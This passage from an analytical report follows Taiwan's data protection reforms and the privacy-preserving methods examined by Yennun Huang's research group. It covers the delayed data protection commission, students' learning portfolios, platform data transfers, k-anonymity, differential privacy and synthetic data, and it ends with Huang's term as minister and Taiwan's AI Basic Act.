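Setting up the independent authority has taken longer. The legislature amended the Personal Data Protection Act in May 2023 to provide for a Personal Data Protection Commission, and a preparatory office opened that December. Further amendments of 11 November 2025 gave the commission its main powers. Agencies will have to report serious data breaches to it and appoint a senior official responsible for data protection.

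The lawyers Chang and Tseng (2026), in *2025 年台灣個人資料保護法修法重點*, explain that the commission will not take instructions from other agencies, but that the law allows six years to transfer supervision of private bodies. The legislature justified the delay by saying that there are very many of these bodies and that they do very different things. In the meantime, companies may still answer to the ministries that Chuang thought lacked an overall view.

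On 17 June 2026, the national law database still listed the commission's provisions as having no start date and the body in charge as a preparatory office. The cabinet sets the start dates for both these provisions and the health insurance data Act, but it is unclear whether it had set either by December 2026. Taiwan has legislated for the authority Chuang wanted in 2015, but as of June 2026 nobody could yet take a complaint to it.

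### School records

Yang Wen-Ting and Chuang (2022) studied another case in which people have little real choice about the reuse of their records. Their article, *從個人資料保護觀點評論高中生學習歷程檔案政策*, examines from a data protection standpoint the learning portfolios that Taiwan introduced for high school students in August 2019. Students compile coursework and activities for university admission, and a national database stores the files. The education ministry argued that the portfolios would make applications less of a burden and the evidence in them more credible.

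Yang and Chuang worried about the imbalance of power. Most of the students are minors, and refusing to take part could hurt their chances of a university place, so their agreement is weak evidence of what they would freely choose. Yang and Chuang expected the database to become Taiwan's largest and most comprehensive on education, which would make it attractive for other uses. They wanted public discussion and expert review before the government settled a policy on releasing it. The article's index entry names both authors but not their affiliations, so the article can't safely be counted as CITI's.

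### Platforms

Private companies also hold public data, and people have even less say over it. In a 2015 article, Chuang points out that online services write their terms of use without users' input. To use a service, people must accept its terms, which let the company collect and process their personal data. Users do not agree on these rules together, as Ostrom's irrigators did for a canal.

Transfers abroad make the problem worse. Facebook, LINE and WeChat handled Taiwanese users' data, but Chuang noted that many foreign services had either no legal representative in Taiwan or only an advertising agent. The Personal Data Protection Act let ministries restrict transfers to countries with inadequate protection, but he saw no sign of routine inspections. He was especially worried about data going to China.

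Chuang contrasts this with the case of Max Schrems, an Austrian who complained that Facebook had passed Europeans' data to American intelligence. Ireland's data protection authority declined to investigate, so Schrems went to court. The EU's top court held that national authorities must look into such complaints. Taiwan had no equivalent authority.

A different gap in surveillance law concerned government requests to internet companies. Taiwan's Communication Security and Surveillance Act required telephone companies to build systems that could assist with interception, and it set out how prosecutors could ask a court for records of who had contacted whom. But Facebook and Google were not generally thought to be telecommunications businesses, so it was unclear what legal basis and procedure the government needed to request the same kind of information from them. Since mid-2014, TAHR had been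 writing to government agencies for figures on how often they made such requests.

An American report of September 2024 on data collection by technology companies prompted a Control Yuan investigation, which found that Taiwan's privacy law might not cover cookies and tracking pixels. These follow people's behaviour without necessarily aiming to identify them. Chuang had made much the same point about profiling in 2015, using cookies as an example.

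CITI has otherwise published little on platform regulation. Taiwan's communications regulator proposed a Digital Intermediary Services Act in 2022 to place duties on online platforms, but no known CITI study examines the draft. Chuang's publication list includes no work devoted to regulating platforms, though it ends in July 2022, too early to show much of a response to the proposal.

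## How far can technical methods protect people in released data?

Chuang's proposal that agencies publish their de-identification methods works only if some method stays safe once it is public. Yennun Huang's group at CITI was looking for such a method. In *Discovery of De-identification Policies Considering Re-identification Risks and Information Loss* (2015), Ruan, Tsai and colleagues, including Huang, tried to balance the risk of re-identifying someone against the detail that analysts lose.

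Two years later, Huang (2017) reviewed the usual remedies in *Data Security and Privacy*, a talk to the dependability working group of IFIP, an international federation of computing societies. Encrypted data is hard to compute on. Outsiders can re-identify people in anonymised records, as they did with Netflix subscribers by matching film ratings to reviews on another site. A gatekeeper can control access to the data, but several of its answers together may still reveal a person's details. Adding random noise was the only remedy Huang listed without an objection, and much of the CITI group's work used it.

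### Hiding in a group

The older method, k-anonymity, hides each person by ensuring that every record in a table shares its identifying traits, such as age, sex and postcode, with at least k − 1 other records. The data holder makes values less precise, so that an age of 34 becomes "30–39", and deletes what still stands out.

Suppose a hospital publishes a table with k = 5. Five patients appear in it as women in their thirties from the same district, and all five have HIV. A neighbour who knows that a 34-year-old woman from that district is in the table can't tell which row is hers, but can still learn that she has HIV because all five rows give the same diagnosis.

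Later refinements address this. One, ℓ-diversity, requires at least ℓ different diagnoses in each group, which would have blocked the hospital's table. Another, t-closeness, limits how far the mix of diagnoses in a group may differ from the mix in the whole table. But as Chen, Yu and Dargahi (2021) point out in *Evaluating the Risk of Disclosure and Utility in a Synthetic Dataset*, all three methods require the holder to decide in advance which columns could identify someone and which are sensitive, and the two are hard to separate. A patient's rare operation is sensitive, for example, but a colleague who already knows about it could use it to find her other illnesses.

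### Adding noise

Differential privacy, which the American computer scientist Cynthia Dwork and others proposed in 2006, makes no assumption about what an outsider knows. It is a condition on the procedure that produces the release. Take two data sets, D₁ and D₂, that are identical except that one contains a record the other lacks. A randomised procedure A is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

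Pr[A(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D₂) ∈ S].

In words, one person's presence can't make any result much more or less likely. With ε = 0.1, the factor e^ε is about 1.11, so joining the data raises the chance of any result by at most 11 per cent or so. With ε = 1 the factor is 2.7. Smaller values of ε therefore protect people better. (The inequality in one of the Huang group's 2017 papers has D₁ on both sides, which is a misprint.)

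Counts are the easiest case. Suppose 40 patients in a district have HIV and the hospital wants to publish the number. One person changes the count by at most 1, so the hospital can satisfy the definition by adding noise from a Laplace distribution centred on zero with a scale of 1/ε. The published figure will be within 3 of the true count 95 per cent of the time at ε = 1, but only within 30 at ε = 0.1, where the hospital might easily publish 25 or 58. Neither error would matter for a national count of 40,000.

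This method protects the five women better, but how much depends on ε. Suppose the hospital publishes noisy counts of HIV-positive and HIV-negative patients in their group, where the true counts are 5 and 0. At ε = 0.1, the negative count comes out higher more than a third of the time, so the neighbour learns little. At ε = 1, the positive count is nearly always higher, and she can still guess. The definition permits this because the other four women's records would have shown much the same pattern without the fifth. For the same reason, the method can't protect Chuang's remote township, where noise meant to hide one resident would not hide a high rate of illness among thousands.

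Repeated questions also weaken the protection that noise gives. Anyone who can ask the same question a hundred times at ε = 1 can average the answers and reduce the standard deviation of the noise to 0.14. The privacy losses add up, so the hundred answers together guarantee only ε = 100, which is no protection in practice. A data holder has to fix a total ε in advance, known as the privacy budget, and stop answering when it runs out. The holder can publish the method and the value of ε without weakening the protection, because it comes from random draws that nobody can predict.

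### Artificial people

An agency that wants to hand over a file can't limit how many queries recipients run on it. It can instead use its whole privacy budget once to build a noisy statistical model of the real table, then generate artificial records from the model. Recipients may query these synthetic data as often as they like.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2017) tested one such method at CITI in *De-identification Technique for IoT Wireless Sensor Network Privacy Protection*. They first ran a field test at a Taiwanese theme park, with more than 50 Bluetooth beacons and about 50 bracelets lent to visitors. The beacons logged which bracelet passed and when, and the researchers could reconstruct an individual visitor's route from the logs. However, they tested the protection on an invented table of 100,000 people instead of on these routes. Park visitors would be harder to hide, because each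 leaves a new record at every beacon, whereas each person in the table had only one row.

Their starting point was DPTable, a method from another research team. It measures which columns are related, adding noise to the measurements, and groups related columns into small tables of counts. It then adds noise to those counts and samples new rows from the tables taken together. With ε = 0.01, a very strict setting, the results were mixed:

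| | Original | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|
| Average age | 53.3 | 53.0 |
| Average height | 168.8 | 166.0 |
| Standard deviation of height | 8.0 | 13.3 |
| Average income | 71.9 | 78.2 |
| People with high blood pressure | 22,187 | 28,072 |
| People with diabetes | 28,536 | 29,900 |

The average ages are almost identical, but a health planner would have overestimated the number of people with high blood pressure by more than a quarter. A single noisy count at the same ε would have a standard deviation of about 141, while the error here is 5,885. The rest of the error presumably comes from releasing a whole table, because one privacy budget has to cover all the small tables and these don't capture every relation between columns. A larger ε would reduce the error but weaken the protection.

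Noise distorts rare values most, because the same amount changes a count of 3 proportionally far more than a count of 3,000. To reduce this distortion, the group used K-aggregation, which starts from the lowest and highest values, merges neighbouring ones until each merged set holds at least k people, and replaces them with their weighted average. With k = 200, the percentage errors at the extremes of body weight became much smaller. However, the extremes no longer appear as separate values, which would hinder research on severe obesity.

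Huang and colleagues present this as a gain in accuracy with no loss of privacy, which is doubtful under the strict definition. K-aggregation uses the exact counts to decide where to merge and what average to publish, so one person's record can change a value in the released table. The paper describes no noise for this step and allocates none of the privacy budget to it.

### Turning ε into a risk

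An official deciding whether to release a file will find it hard to tell whether a differential privacy setting of ε = 0.1 is safe enough. In *Differential privacy-based data de-identification protection and risk evaluation system*, Tsou, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2017) called the definition of differential privacy abstract for users and the existing methods impractical for most applications. They designed a system that uses noise to make synthetic data and estimates the disclosure risk before the owner passes the data to buyers.

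Huang's talk gives an example of such an estimate. Someone who knows that a person is 159 cm tall and weighs 60 kg looks for matching rows in a synthetic table, allowing for noise of up to 10 in height and 20 in weight. Five rows fit, so the risk of picking the right one is 1/5. Huang gives a risk of 2/5 for the person's HIV status, apparently because two of the five rows have the right value. On that reading, the risk for the five women would be 5/5, and the hospital would know not to publish.

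A score like this is easier to understand than ε but guarantees less, because it assumes the outsider knows only height and weight. Chen and colleagues also object that a risk measure by Tsou and others, which works from the likely size of the noise, applies only to data made by adding Laplace noise. Newer methods sample fresh rows from a model, so no artificial row corresponds to a real person whose risk one could count. Chen and colleagues add that ε has no direct relation to the probability of re-identifying someone, and that nobody has worked out how it relates to legal terms such as "singling out".

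In the same year, one of these critics, Chia-Mu Yu, co-wrote *(k,ε,δ)-Anonymization* with Huang and others (Tsou, Alraja and colleagues 2021). The paper combines k-anonymity with differential privacy. The δ in its title usually stands for a small probability that the protection falls short of ε. Huang had put such combinations on his research agenda in 2017.

The group also tested a simpler precaution, reducing the number of dimensions in a data set. In *Exploring the relationship between dimensionality reduction and private data release*, Tai, Li and colleagues (2018) found in experiments that this protected people about as well as k-anonymity. Doing it first also meant less blurring and deletion afterwards. Unlike a proof of differential privacy, however, experimental results on some data sets give no assurance about others.

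### Standards and a guide

Taiwan's government needed a working definition of de-identification before any of these papers came out. According to Farn, the Ministry of Justice explained on 17 November 2014 that de-identified data must not identify a specific person directly or indirectly, and this made technical standards more urgent. Two national standards followed, CNS 29191 and CNS 29100-2. The economics ministry's standards bureau issued the second in September 2019, basing it on the Personal Data Protection Act and international standards. That standard sets requirements for how an organisation manages the de-identification process.

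The Industrial Technology Research Institute (ITRI), a separate research body, helped put these standards into practice. Hwang (2021), a director there, writes that its team, working with outside lawyers and academics, had advised many government agencies, financial institutions and telecoms companies. Hwang doesn't name the academics. Some may have come from CITI, but there is no evidence that they did.

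In January 2024 the Ministry of Digital Affairs published *隱私強化技術應用指引*, a guide to privacy-enhancing technologies. It covers differential privacy, synthetic data and three ways for organisations to compute on data without handing them over in readable form. The ministry warns that k-anonymity is becoming less effective, citing a US Census Bureau team that combined the protected results of the 2010 census with other public data and partly reconstructed 46 per cent of the content. The ministry also acknowledges that differential privacy works badly on tables with many columns or widely scattered values, and that synthetic data can still reveal whether a particular person was in the original data.

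The ministry cautions that data that have gone through one of these processes do not automatically count as legally de-identified, and that a high privacy budget may leave people identifiable. The authority in charge of the Personal Data Protection Act has to decide case by case whether the Act still applies. An organisation can still cite its use of the technology as evidence that it took proportionate security measures.

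None of this can be confidently traced to CITI. The guide's chapters on differential privacy and synthetic data credit Dwork, the Census Bureau, Google and others, and cite no paper by Huang's group. The group used the same mathematics, but so did many other researchers. The clearest documented link runs from the government to CITI, through the science ministry's funding of the theme park paper. Huang also did not commission the guide as minister, since Audrey Tang still ran the Ministry of Digital Affairs when it came out.

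### Huang as minister

The Ministry of Digital Affairs did not advertise privacy technology as a priority during Huang's term, from May 2024 to September 2025. Its *Minister Huang's 100 Days in Office* listed the three main initiatives as fighting fraud, making communications more resilient and developing the digital economy. Huang named the same three at a press conference in June 2025.

That month the Ministry of Digital Affairs also released a bill much closer to his research, the *Draft Act on Promoting the Development of Data Innovation and Utilization*. As well as covering government data and AI training, it would encourage companies to share their own data and would promote "data altruism", the voluntary contribution of data by the private sector. Public consultation ran from 16 June to 15 August 2025, and Huang left office about two weeks after it closed. The ministry sent the bill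 to the cabinet for review in March 2026 and lists no later step. It is unclear whether the cabinet had sent it to the legislature by December.

Huang was the minister responsible when the bill came out, and his background makes it plausible that he cared about it. His career links CITI to the bill, but there is no sign that the drafters relied on a CITI paper for any provision.

The link to Taiwan's AI Basic Act is weaker still. The National Science and Technology Council, a different body, drafted it in 2024, according to Taiwan Today's *Artificial Intelligence Fundamental Act passes* (2025). The council consulted the public that summer, while Huang was minister, but the legislature passed the Act on 23 December 2025, after he had left. It took effect on 14 January 2026, as Digital Policy Alert's *Legislative Yuan adopted Basic Law on Artificial Intelligence including data protection regulation*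 records. The Act's broad aims include human-centred research, a safe environment for AI and the protection of basic rights, according to TIPLO's *Taiwan's AI Basic Act clears legislature* (2026). Much of the detail has to come later. The financial news site cnyes reported that in May 2026 the premier announced a national AI strategy committee that he would head, and that the council was to draft the country's first national AI development guidelines.

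### Low risk is not permission

Supporters of these methods think the methods can largely resolve the conflict between protecting privacy and using data. Hwang argues that AI needs medical, business and government data that the law bars from direct use, and that de-identification lets owners benefit from them "without violating personal privacy". He reports that analyses of ITRI's synthetic data came within 5 per cent of the accuracy of analyses of real data. This is far better than the results in the 2017 CITI table. However, ITRI adds differential privacy only when a client needs stronger protection, and Hwang doesn't make clear whether the 5 per cent figure applies to data protected in this way.

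Differential privacy gives supporters a better argument. If including a patient's record changes the chance of any published result by at most a tenth, she risks very little by staying in the data, and researchers lose something if she and many others leave. Someone who worries only about exposure should probably accept this argument, provided the data holder has chosen a small ε and applied the method correctly.

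People may also object to how their data are used, not just to being exposed. Liu I-Chun (2017), in *Personal Data Privacy and De-identification in the Age of Big Data*, explains that large-scale analysis looks for connections nobody foresaw, so the people who collect data often can't say what they will use them for. Adding noise to the data doesn't solve this problem. A patient may not want her records to help develop a product she disapproves of, even if nobody could find her in them. This objection was part of the dispute over the health insurance database, in which the Constitutional Court required a way to opt out.

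The usual form of differential privacy also protects people only from those who receive the release, not from the insurer, which still holds the exact records. Huang and colleagues discussed an alternative for sensors in which each device randomises its data before sending them, so the collector never sees the true values. Google had used this method in its Chrome browser. It suits statistics about browser settings but wouldn't suit a hospital bill, because the insurer has to know what to pay.

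The digital ministry doesn't rely on technology alone either. Its guide recommends that organisations sharing processed data with chosen recipients also require signed undertakings, restrict how the recipients use the data and control where the data go next. When the ministry began collecting books for a Taiwanese AI training corpus in September 2026, it asked for permission first. Authors, publishers and e-book platforms signed consent forms at the launch, whereas patients in the health insurance database have to opt out if they object to the use of their data.
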